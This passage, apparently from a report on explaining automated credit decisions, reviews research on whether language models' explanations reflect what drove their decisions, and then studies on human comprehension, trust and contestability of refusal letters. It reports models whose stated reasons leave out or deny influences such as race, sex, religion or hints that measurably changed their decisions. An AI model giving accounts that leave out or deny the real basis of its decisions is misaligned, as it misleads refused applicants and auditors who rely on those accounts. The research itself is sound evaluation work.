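A program scored the responses by looking for words such as "hint", "notice" and "observe", so it would count "I see no hints" as an acknowledgement. Nobody checked its results by hand. When Mehta told the models to report hints in questions that contained none, the program counted acknowledgements in 68.2% of 220 trials. The models may have invented hints, the program may have miscounted, or both may have happened. Either problem would also affect the 100% rate. In a later experiment with seven kinds of hint, the rate under the same order was only 85% to 90%.

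The order to report also changes the decision. In a separate comparison, it reduced accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of hints that models followed from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta warns that the conditions used different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a lender can't safely rerun a refused application with an order to disclose everything and treat the new account as an explanation of the original refusal.

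### Race, sex and religion in hiring and lending

Hints are useful because the tester knows exactly what she added, but real loan files rarely contain them. Details about the applicant are more likely to matter. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills in both versions but never mentioned sex. They credited the younger candidate with the problem-solving skills for the job in one version, and the older candidate with more experience of life and work in the other.

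Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models' hiring decisions on real résumés, changing the names to signal race and sex. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

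A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o both found no mention of race or sex in any of the models' justifications. The strongest evidence comes from the 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. Its reasoning did not acknowledge either factor for any of them.

Removing names would not solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly white colleges of similar standing. Telling the model to ignore the factor may not work either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models assessing Japanese résumés were biased towards women, even when the prompt told them to disregard name and gender.

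All these tests began with a factor that somebody already suspected. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for others. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. For each suggestion, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without. The program then runs both versions and calculates:

Effect = (changes to approval − changes to refusal) ÷ number of pairs

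"Changes to approval" counts the pairs in which only the version with the detail gets the loan. A detail is an unmentioned influence if the two counts differ by more than chance would explain, and if at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions include an account that cites the detail.

The researchers applied this to hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications, with seven models from 2025. In lending they found:

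| Detail | Models affected | Favoured applicants | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 5 | Women | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Command of English | 3 | Proficient speakers | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Tone of the application | 2 | Formal writers | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Race or ethnicity | 2 | Minorities | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religion | 1 | Minorities | 3.7 |

Language and tone are especially relevant to lenders because an audit that checked only protected characteristics would miss their effect. An applicant could be rejected for awkward writing and receive a letter that mentions only debt.

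Two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, giving the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation seems reasonable on its own. Across all the pairs in which the decision changed, only 12.4% of the explanations mentioned religion.

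A single pair like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation can also change a decision. The usual formula for the test, applied to the reported effect and significance level, implies that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Random variation would produce about as many changes in each direction, so it could account for about 260 of them, 130 each way. Only the surplus of about 90 shows that religion mattered.

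The search seems reliable when it finds something. When the researchers planted biases in a model's instructions and told the model to hide them, the program detected 85% of them and always got their direction right. It also correctly set aside every bias that the model stated openly. Repeated runs did not find exactly the same influences, but they never contradicted one another. The altered applications may still have differed in more than the intended detail, although a separate check removed 42% of the proposed details for reasons of this kind.

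Arcuschin and colleagues count a detail as mentioned even if the account dismisses it, so the definition also accepts some false accounts. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that statement would be worse than not mentioning it, but the program would count it as disclosure. A tester checking a letter should count a false denial as a failure.

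### Scoring an account against measured effects

Matton and colleagues combine the two parts of the test into one score. They first measure how much a detail affects the decision, by comparing the probability of each possible answer before and after the detail changes:

Effect = sum over all answers of (probability after) × ln (probability after ÷ probability before)

The effect is 0 if nothing changes. In the nursing example, swapping the sexes raised the first candidate's share from 26% to 70% and lowered the second's from 74% to 30%:

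0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) = 0.42

The second measurement is the share of explanations that present the detail as an influence, which was 0% for sex. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements across all the details in the question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the details that affected the decision and close to −1 if they mostly cite those that didn't.

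Suppose the lender's language model gives income, credit use and postcode effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and its letters cite them 90%, 80% and 0% of the time. The correlation is almost −1, which is fair because the letters never cite the most influential factor. But if the letters cited the same factors 1%, 2% and 6% of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though 94% of the letters would leave out the most influential factor. The correlation measures whether factors with larger effects are cited more often than the others, but not how often any factor is cited. A lender that uses it should also report how often its letters omit each influential factor.

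The method's main advantage is that it shows which factors the explanations hide. On questions about social bias, Matton and colleagues found that the explanations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of both social bias and the models' own safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

### Changing the model from the inside

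A paired-input test changes what the model reads. Someone with access to the model's internals can also change its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. This lets them test whether something inside the model affects both its decision and its explanation of that decision.

Karvonen and Marks did the first half of this. At each layer, they averaged the model's activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction corresponding to race. While the model assessed a résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for sex. In four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, this reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1.

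Karvonen and Marks had found the directions with a separate set of invented texts, so the result is good evidence that the models were using an internal representation of race and sex that their accounts never mentioned. The directions may include other information too, and one model lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test after the change. They did not examine whether the accounts changed along with the decisions.

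#### Training models to give better accounts

The results of such experiments can also serve as training material. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ran thousands of interventions on a model and trained explainers to state the results. There were three tasks:

- describe what kind of text activates a given internal feature;
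- predict how the output changes if activations from another input replace some of the model's own;
- predict how the answer changes if a hint is removed from the question.

The third task is closest to a refusal letter. The explainer had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
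|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. Its ordinary accounts of what influenced it were therefore nearly useless. Training made them much more accurate, but one answer in six was still wrong, and the wrong answers would look just like the right ones. The explanations also came from a separately trained copy of the model, while the original kept making the decisions. If a lender trained its model this way and then used the new version to decide loans, the explanations would describe the old version's decisions.

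In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answers would change without a hint, using explanations based on its behaviour before training. They also penalised the model for changing its ordinary answers, but the answers still drifted. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations and the model gave one of them, its explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories, where the influence was whether the prompt presented the user as the author. It was 63% for refusals of requests, where the influence was the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

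This result suggests that the model had learned to consult its own behaviour and was not just repeating what it had learned. To test this from the inside, Guo and colleagues took two questions with the same hint, where removing it changed the answer to only one. They copied activations from one question to the other at a particular layer and position, both while the model was answering and while it was explaining. They measured each effect as:

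Shift = (patched output − original output) ÷ (source output − original output)

Here "output" means how strongly the model prefers a particular response. A shift of 0 means the copied activations had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the output became the same as for the source question. Across layers and positions, the shifts in the answer and in the explanation had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is inevitable, since both depend on the same question. But the correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty, so the higher figure probably reflects a real link between deciding and explaining.

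The link also held for new behaviour. While training a model on explanations, the researchers also taught it to answer nonsense questions that it could not have seen before, without giving it any explanations of those answers. For 90.5% of these questions, it then correctly explained the effect of a hint. This is promising for developers, who could combine explanation training with other training without preparing new explanations for every change in behaviour. However, when the researchers asked for explanations, they always pointed to one possible influence and asked what would happen without it. A refused applicant needs the model to work out for itself which of many details mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied less structured conversations and found that training on explanations produced confident accounts that were often wrong.

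#### Asking ordinary models about a hidden change

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether ordinary models notice changes to their own computation. He altered the activations of eight open-weight models (up to 15 billion parameters) while they worked on standard test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. He also asked this in matched *sham* runs, where he altered nothing. Without these runs, a model that always answered "yes" would seem to detect every change.

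The models did no better than chance. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the probability that a model's report ranked the altered run above the sham was about 50.07%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ferrara also showed statistically that any advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.15 percentage points, which is stronger evidence than the absence of a significant difference.

The models had information about the alterations that they mostly did not put into words. A simple classifier that read the activations of two of them could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. When it read activations at later layers, it made no mistakes on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained one model to report such changes. It then correctly classified 100 new alterations of the same kind, at the same place in the model, and 100 shams. One model without this training gave the same yes-or-no answer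 every time, but its stated confidence distinguished altered runs from shams 64.7% of the time.

Compared with the hint experiments, this is better evidence that an ordinary model's answer to a direct question can fail to reflect what happened inside it. It also complicates Mehta's distinction between behaviour and ability, because the model lacked the ability to report, and training could supply it. But an artificial disturbance is an unusual thing to ask about, and a model that can't detect one might still correctly describe the effect of an applicant's income. Larger models may also do better. Ferrara cites an earlier experiment by Jack Lindsey in which a large model sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into its activations, and sometimes named it.

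### Does a model know more about itself than an observer can learn?

In Li and colleagues' version of an idea called *privileged access*, a model that learns to explain its own computations can explain them more accurately than another model with the same training can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses.

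The best evidence that a model can explain itself better than another model can is the 25-point gap between Qwen's and Llama's explanations of how Qwen responds to hints. In another task, a more capable Llama model, nearly nine times larger, was still worse than Llama-3.1-8B itself at describing the smaller model's internal features. Aligning the two models' activations first helped, but on most measures it closed only part of the gap. Guo and colleagues add that a model can track its own behaviour even when it learns from another model's explanations. They trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's behaviour only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, but the share that matched its own fell from 88% to 69%.

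Other results suggest that this access is limited or not really private. In the feature-description task, the older Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself (77.0 versus 76.2 out of 100), so an explainer may only need to be similar to the model it explains. Ferrara describes work by Singh and colleagues, who found that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to their input. A model that reports something odd may therefore just be reacting to an anomaly, as an outsider could. In Mayne and colleagues' prediction experiments, explanations by unrelated models were about 90% as useful as self-explanations.

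Both sides can be right, because they studied different things. Models can learn to answer narrow questions about themselves better than most other models can. There is much less evidence that an ordinary model uses any such knowledge when asked to write a refusal letter.

The dispute also matters less to a tester who can run the model. Li and colleagues got the correct answers in their training data by running the model with and without the hint, so even a perfectly trained explainer would give the tester only what she could learn from those two runs. The explainer is faster, which helps when there are hundreds of possible influences and too little time to test them all. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings, people must always check self-explanations against more rigorous methods.

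### What a tester can certify about one refusal

To find out why a model refused a particular person, the tester has to repeat the paired test on that person's application, with the same model version, instructions and settings. A statistical finding about the model is not enough. If a minority religion raises approval rates by 3.7 points overall, it made no difference to most applicants.

Suppose the tester runs the loan applicant's file 20 times with the applicant's listed postcode and 20 times with an unlisted one. The model refuses the loan 18 times with the listed postcode and 5 times with the unlisted one, and none of its 40 accounts mentions the postcode. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester can certify that, for this file and this model, the postcode greatly raised the probability of refusal and the letter left it out.

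She cannot be certain that it decided the refusal the applicant actually received, because the model sometimes refuses her without it. She can work out a minimum probability:

(0.90 − 0.25) ÷ 0.90 = 0.72

If the rates in the 20 runs are accurate, at least 72% of refusals like this one would not have happened with an unlisted postcode. More runs would make the estimate more precise. If the lender's settings make the model give the same decision every time, one run of each version is enough to show that the postcode reversed the decision.

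The same procedure works for the reasons the letter does give, and the tester should change these both separately and together. A lender could treat the model's account as a list of possible reasons, test each one, and put only the confirmed ones in the letter.

No current method can show that an explanation mentions every influence on a decision. A tester might change the postcode, name and tone of an application and find no unmentioned influence among them, but a detail she didn't test might have mattered. An automated search can test more details, but Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only influences that the language model suggests.

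Internal checks can show that a representation of race contributed to a set of decisions, or that a trained model's answers and explanations rely on some of the same computation. The published experiments do not yet show that anyone can read all the reasons for a single loan refusal from a model's activations.

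## Testing whether the person understands the decision and can contest it

Suppose the lender goes back to its formula and sends the fuller letter, which gives the pass mark, the three factors and the 12 points for the postcode. An auditor runs the formula and confirms that every sentence in the letter is true. The applicant may still not know why the lender refused her or what she could say in reply. The only way to find out whether she understands is to ask her, or people like her.

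### A comprehension test for a refusal letter

A useful test covers what decided the case, what would have changed the result, what would not have changed it, and what could be wrong. For the loan letter, the questions might be:

| Topic | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What decided it | Which factor made the biggest difference to your result? | The postcode |
| What would have changed it | Which would have got you the loan, an income of €3,000 or 20% of your credit in use? | 20% of credit in use, which gives 32 points. The higher income gives only 29. |
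| What would not have changed it | Would an income of €2,800 and 30% of your credit in use have been enough? | No, that gives 30 points. |
| What could be wrong | Which mistake in our records is worth reporting, an income €100 too low, or a credit card that isn't yours and raises your use from 20% to 35%? | The card. Correcting the income adds only half a point. |

A reader can answer all four questions from the fuller letter, though the third takes some arithmetic. Readers of the original letter, which mentioned only income and use of credit, would probably get the first and third wrong. The third question matters because a person who gets it wrong may spend a year on improvements that still leave her below the pass mark.

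People can also answer correctly from general knowledge. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that most people would say a higher grade improves someone's chance of a university place, even without seeing the algorithm. They therefore hid the names of some attributes and asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. A lender can't hide the names in a real letter, but a tester can add a comparison group that sees only the decision, as in a simulatability test.

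Multiple-choice questions can also give hints, since a reader who sees the postcode among the options can guess that it may matter. It is better to begin with an open question. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 30 people to explain in their own words an Austrian system designed to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. They assessed the answers with a framework from education research that defines understanding as the ability to explain a subject, interpret it, apply it, see it from other perspectives, empathise with unfamiliar values, and reflect on one's own blind spots. For a refusal letter, explaining and applying probably matter most, since an applicant doesn't need to empathise with the lender to appeal.

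### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction are not enough

Asking people whether they found a letter clear and whether they trust the decision is much easier than testing their understanding, but their answers can differ widely from test results. Cheng and colleagues' experiment in August 2018 is an early example. They trained a linear model to sort applicants to a graduate programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some of the 199 participants saw a chart of how each attribute contributed to the result, and some could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions.

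| What participants saw | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Chart, adjustable details | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |
| No chart, adjustable details | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Chart, fixed examples | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| No chart, fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

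Cheng and colleagues write that all four explanations improved understanding, but their own figures show no significant gain for the one that used fixed examples without a chart. Trust did not change significantly in any group. Some participants objected to a machine making the decision at all, and explaining how it works would not resolve that objection.

People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to how well they understood. The chart raised their scores by about one question but did not raise their ratings. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher and trusted the algorithm more, but did not score significantly better.

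The participants were judging other people's applications, and a refusal of their own might have affected their trust more. Later studies found that trust can also rise or fall:

- In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), charts of biased models that stated the size and direction of each factor's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. Lower trust is the right response to a biased model.
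- In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. The increase in trust was partly linked to people's feeling that they understood, but both measures were self-ratings.
- *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value and counterfactuals with a range. Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust over no explanation. For the loan letter, this favours "an income of €3,600 or more" over "an income of €3,600".
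- *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), a small study of a health app and not of an AI decision, found that only 17 of 46 people who had received an explanation scored 70% or more on questions about it. Those who understood it better were no more likely to trust the app.

Taken together, these results give no fixed relationship between understanding and trust, so neither can stand in for the other.

The most worrying result is that explanations can make people less inclined to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, confidence that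 the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

Appeals may fall because people correctly conclude that they would lose, or because a considerate tone reassures people who would have won. The press release gives no comprehension scores and does not compare sound rulings with mistaken ones, so the figures are consistent with both. They do support Metikoš's concern that an explanation may calm someone with good grounds for complaint. A court or lender should therefore not report fewer appeals as proof that its explanations work.

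### Explanations that persuade without informing

People can rate an explanation highly even if nobody has checked that it accurately describes the system. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why a system had labelled a product review as real or fake. One highlighted the words that had most influenced a trained classifier. The other gave a short list of reasons in plain prose, for example that the reviewer had described the same purchase as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

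A language model wrote the prose. It was instructed to classify the review itself, give the kinds of reasons that ten interviewees had said they looked for, and make the result convincing and trustworthy. The instructions did not mention what had influenced the trained classifier. Participants preferred the prose on all six measures, including trust, satisfaction and understandability. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so participants were probably rating their overall impression rather than separate qualities. Naveed and colleagues did not assess whether the explanations were faithful, and they warn about persuasive accounts that have little substance.

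Readers may also check less once they have an explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI system's advice about a shift plan. Participants liked the explanations, but these had no significant effect on how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Their attention shifted from the plan they needed to check to the explanation.

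*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations in words increased reliance on AI, and combining words with numbers increased blind trust. A lender that attaches figures to a plain letter therefore risks impressing readers who never use them.

Schmude and colleagues' framework lists "not knowing that we do not understand" among the barriers to understanding. A tester can measure this by asking people how confident they are in each answer and counting the wrong answers they were confident about. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised confidence far more than accuracy. The tester can also give one group a letter with no specific information, such as "We carefully assessed your application against a wide range of financial indicators." If this letter gets the same ratings as the real one, the ratings are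 measuring tone. If it also gets the same comprehension scores, readers learned nothing they could use from the real letter.

### Faithful or intelligible

Naveed and colleagues think their results suggest that a technically faithful explanation may mean nothing to the people who receive it, while one that makes sense to them may have no reliable connection to what the system did. They call this dilemma an "epistemic double bind" because the two kinds of explanation are judged by different standards.

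Their experiment does not establish a conflict between faithfulness and intelligibility, because the two explanations differed in format as well as source. The faithful one was a set of highlighted words and the intelligible one was prose. They did not test prose that described the classifier's actual reasons. Cheng and colleagues' chart is evidence against a conflict, since it showed the model's real workings and improved comprehension, although a linear model is an easy case.

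Naveed and colleagues propose judging an explanation by both standards. It should make the system's decision procedure intelligible and checkable, and connect the decision to evidence in the world that people can assess. "Your postcode took off 12 points" meets the first standard, and the default figures for her area would help meet the second.

Meske and colleagues have a more direct reply, which is that simplifying an explanation gives up completeness and not faithfulness. For them the test is "not how much is said but whether what is said holds". They also separate five qualities that people often confuse. Take the sentence "We took off 12 points because many borrowers in your postcode default":

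- It is *plausible* if it makes sense to the reader.
- It has *fidelity* if the formula really took off 12 points for that reason.
- It is *truthful* if many borrowers there really do default.
- It has *domain validity* if credit professionals accept such figures as evidence.
- It is *actionable* if it helps the reader decide what to do.

If the postcode list is out of date, the explanation gives the system's real reason, but that reason is factually wrong. The applicant then has grounds for a complaint, which a single rating of "clarity" would not reveal.

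Meske and colleagues' reply seems right for most refusals, because a lender can describe them truthfully in a few sentences. Applied carelessly, it would let the lender leave out the postcode, since the other two reasons are also true. They prevent this by letting the lender omit only secondary factors and requiring that any factor presented as decisive really was decisive. The conflict is harder to avoid when hundreds of inputs interact, because any short list may misrepresent the whole. Even then, the lender can truthfully report the result of an intervention test.

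### Recourse and contestability

An applicant who understands the letter can either accept the decision and change her circumstances, which researchers call *recourse*, or argue that the decision was wrong, which is *contestability*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking, because it aims at a different decision next time, and contestability as backward-looking, because it aims to change a past decision.

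The counterfactual about the applicant's credit use helps with recourse, while the one about her postcode helps her contest the decision. Huang and Grote note that people often cannot easily change the facts they can contest, such as race, sex or age, so one counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes.

Recourse also relies on the lender's good faith. It leaves the work of changing the decision to the applicant, which is unfair if the lender made the mistake.

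### What it means for a decision to be wrong

The right to contest an automated decision is of little use without an account of what would show the decision was mistaken. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) base such an account on the decision-maker's own aims in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a decision is *normatively correct* if it approves someone who will repay or refuses someone who won't. "Normative" here refers to the lender's principle, which may not be fair.

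Since the lender can't see the future, it relies on features such as income and sets a limit on the risk it will take. Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of people with features *x* who repay, and let τ be the lender's threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision, the one that the features justify, is:

Approve if *p*(*x*) > τ

The lender doesn't know *p*(*x*) either. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and recorded features, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. Its *actual* decision is therefore:

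Approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ

Suppose a lender requires at least a 90% chance of repayment, and 93% of people with an applicant's features repay, but the model estimates 86%, so the lender refuses her. The refusal is epistemically incorrect. If she would have defaulted, it is still normatively correct, but by luck.

Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest.

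| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person will repay | Facts about her that the lender neglected |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her features justify | Disagreement between equally good models, or wrong data |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for her or for someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with common sense |
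| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her or for someone with similar features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

The two lower levels are weak because almost every model gets some cases wrong. A model can be wrong about someone similar to the applicant and still decide the applicant's case correctly.

### Why counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors fall short

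People usually find fault with an explanation by comparing it with a rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of German credit records. It refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This seems absurd, since people who differ so little should get the same decision, and asking for more should not help. The model was a decision tree that they had allowed to overfit. Its accuracy was 68%, lower than if it had approved everybody, because 70% of the borrowers were good risks.

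The absurdity shows that something is wrong, but the refusal may still be right, because perhaps the model should have refused both requests. In a simple artificial example, each applicant has one feature, *x*, between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals *x*. The threshold is 50%, so the lender should approve people with *x* above 0.5. But its model estimates the chance as 2*x* below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* above it, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

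*Counterfactuals.* The model refuses a loan applicant at 0.20 and would approve her at 0.26. She can fairly say that two people this similar should get the same decision. Both should be refused, because their true chances of repaying are 20% and 26%, so the model's mistake is that it would approve someone at 0.26.

For someone whose *x* is 0.60, LIME correctly reports that a higher *x* lowers the model's estimate. A higher *x* should raise it, so the estimates are wrong. But the model still correctly approves everyone whose *x* is between 0.5 and 0.7.

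For someone at 0.55, one perfectly reliable anchor is the rule that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. This rule conflicts with the sound principle that the lender should refuse anyone below 0.5, and it shows that the model wrongly approves anyone at 0.49. The approval at 0.55 is still correct.

The Anchors argument relies on an example in which the person at 0.55 is outside the principle that the rule violates. If a sound principle did cover the applicant, such as "anyone with this income and no debts should get the loan", a refusal would contradict it, and she could show without Anchors that the decision about her was wrong. But principles without exceptions are rare in lending. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a high salary may not justify a loan if the person also has large debts.

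All these arguments depend on the rule of thumb, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently although they are almost the same age.

### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

#### Equally good models disagree

A lender makes many arbitrary choices when it trains a model, such as the random seed. Other choices would have produced models that perform about as well overall but decide some individual cases differently, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. If an applicant's refusal depended on such a choice, the lender has little reason to refuse the applicant rather than approve them.

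Suppose the invented lender refits its formula 100 times and finds that all the versions predict defaults about equally well. The weights for income and credit use hardly change, but the postcode penalty ranges from 4 to 14 points. The applicant would score 38 without any penalty, so she passes whenever it is 6 points or less. This happens in 40 versions, and the other 60 refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues calculate:

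Minimum error rate = smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse) = 40%

At least 40% of the models that the lender's training process produces are wrong about her, because the 60 refusals are wrong if she should get the loan and the 40 approvals are wrong if she shouldn't.

This figure is the smallest share of the models that must be wrong about her, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the lender's model is one of the 60 that got it right. The formula can also understate the strength of her case. If 90 of the 100 models would have approved her, it gives a minimum error rate of only 10%, although her refusal looks like an accident. The lender should therefore tell her what share of the models would have approved her. By itself, approval by 40 of the 100 seems enough to require a fresh look by a person, while approval by 90 comes close to justifying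 a reversal.

The lender should choose the alternative models at random and without reference to the applicant. Otherwise, it could pick models that agree with its decision. It also needs a fair number of them, because if equally good models split evenly over a case, two chosen at random will agree about half the time, and the estimated disagreement will then be zero.

#### The data are wrong

Suppose the credit bureau has included a card that belongs to somebody with the same name. The applicant's true use of credit is 20%, not 35%:

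Score = 40 + 12 − 8 − 12 = 32

The lender should approve the loan. It could reject this argument only by saying that its own formula gives the wrong answer for correct data. If the applicant's true figure were 25%, she would score 30, so the lender should correct the record but would still refuse her.

She needs to see the data to find the mistake, and to know what the system would do with the right figures. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have limited "what-if" access, which would let them submit a few altered applications and see the results.

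#### The lender neglected relevant evidence

A decision can be right given the features a model uses but wrong given everything known about the person. Suppose the lender accepts only applicants with more than a 90% chance of repaying. Of 100 people with the applicant's income, credit use and postcode, 85 repay, so refusing her is correct given those features. She then shows that she has paid her rent on time for five years, which the model doesn't consider.

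| Group | People | Repay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with her three features | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| With a good rent record | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Without one | 40 | 28 | 70% |

With the rent record included, she is above the threshold, so the lender should approve her by its own standard. In practice, the lender rarely has the figures in the second row. The applicant has to argue that her evidence matters enough to change the decision, and the two sides usually end up negotiating.

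Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, which their artificial example uses, but not for stricter ones. Suppose 94 of 100 applicants would repay, and a lender with a 90% threshold approves them all and makes 6 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom 44 would repay. The lender now refuses the second group, because its 88% repayment rate is below the threshold, and makes 44 mistakes by refusing people who would have repaid.

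More evidence is still better if mistakes are weighted by their cost. A 90% threshold makes sense for a lender that loses nine times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer. The 6 defaults then cost as much as 54 wrong refusals, which is more than the cost of 44. Lenders should therefore still consider all the evidence, but doing so protects their own interests and does not guarantee fewer wrong refusals.

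### Enough for a review or enough to overturn

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about standard counterfactuals, but give them a larger role. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review or a rerun as a kind of revocation. They require only that the evidence be good enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues mostly ask whether it is good enough to overturn the decision, which is a higher standard.

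The two papers also address different errors. Freiesleben and colleagues judge the lender by its own aims and deliberately set aside complaints about discrimination. A counterfactual may be the central evidence for those complaints. In Huang and Grote's example, an employer rejects Kenji and explains that one more year of experience would have got him the job. He would also have got it if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on the fact about race even if the extra year is the smaller change, because race is not a permissible reason. Similarly, if the law or the lender's own policy forbids the use of postcodes, the counterfactual about the loan applicant's postcode supports a demand for review without any evidence that she would repay.

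She has to receive that counterfactual first, and Huang and Grote doubt that a lender can choose the right ones for everybody. Sometimes only a combination reveals the problem, as when a white woman and a Black man would both be rejected but a white man would not. With five yes-or-no features that might be impermissible, there are 31 combinations to check. Many cases also depend on facts that only the person knows:

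- Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, challenged employers' use of personality tests. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work.
- Yaojun, an invented patient, gets a prediction of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But he has thalassemia, which tends to cause too much iron, and the pattern doesn't fit him.
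- Aisha, an invented mortgage applicant, is refused because the bank has the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. It would be simpler for the bank to show her its records and ask whether they are right.

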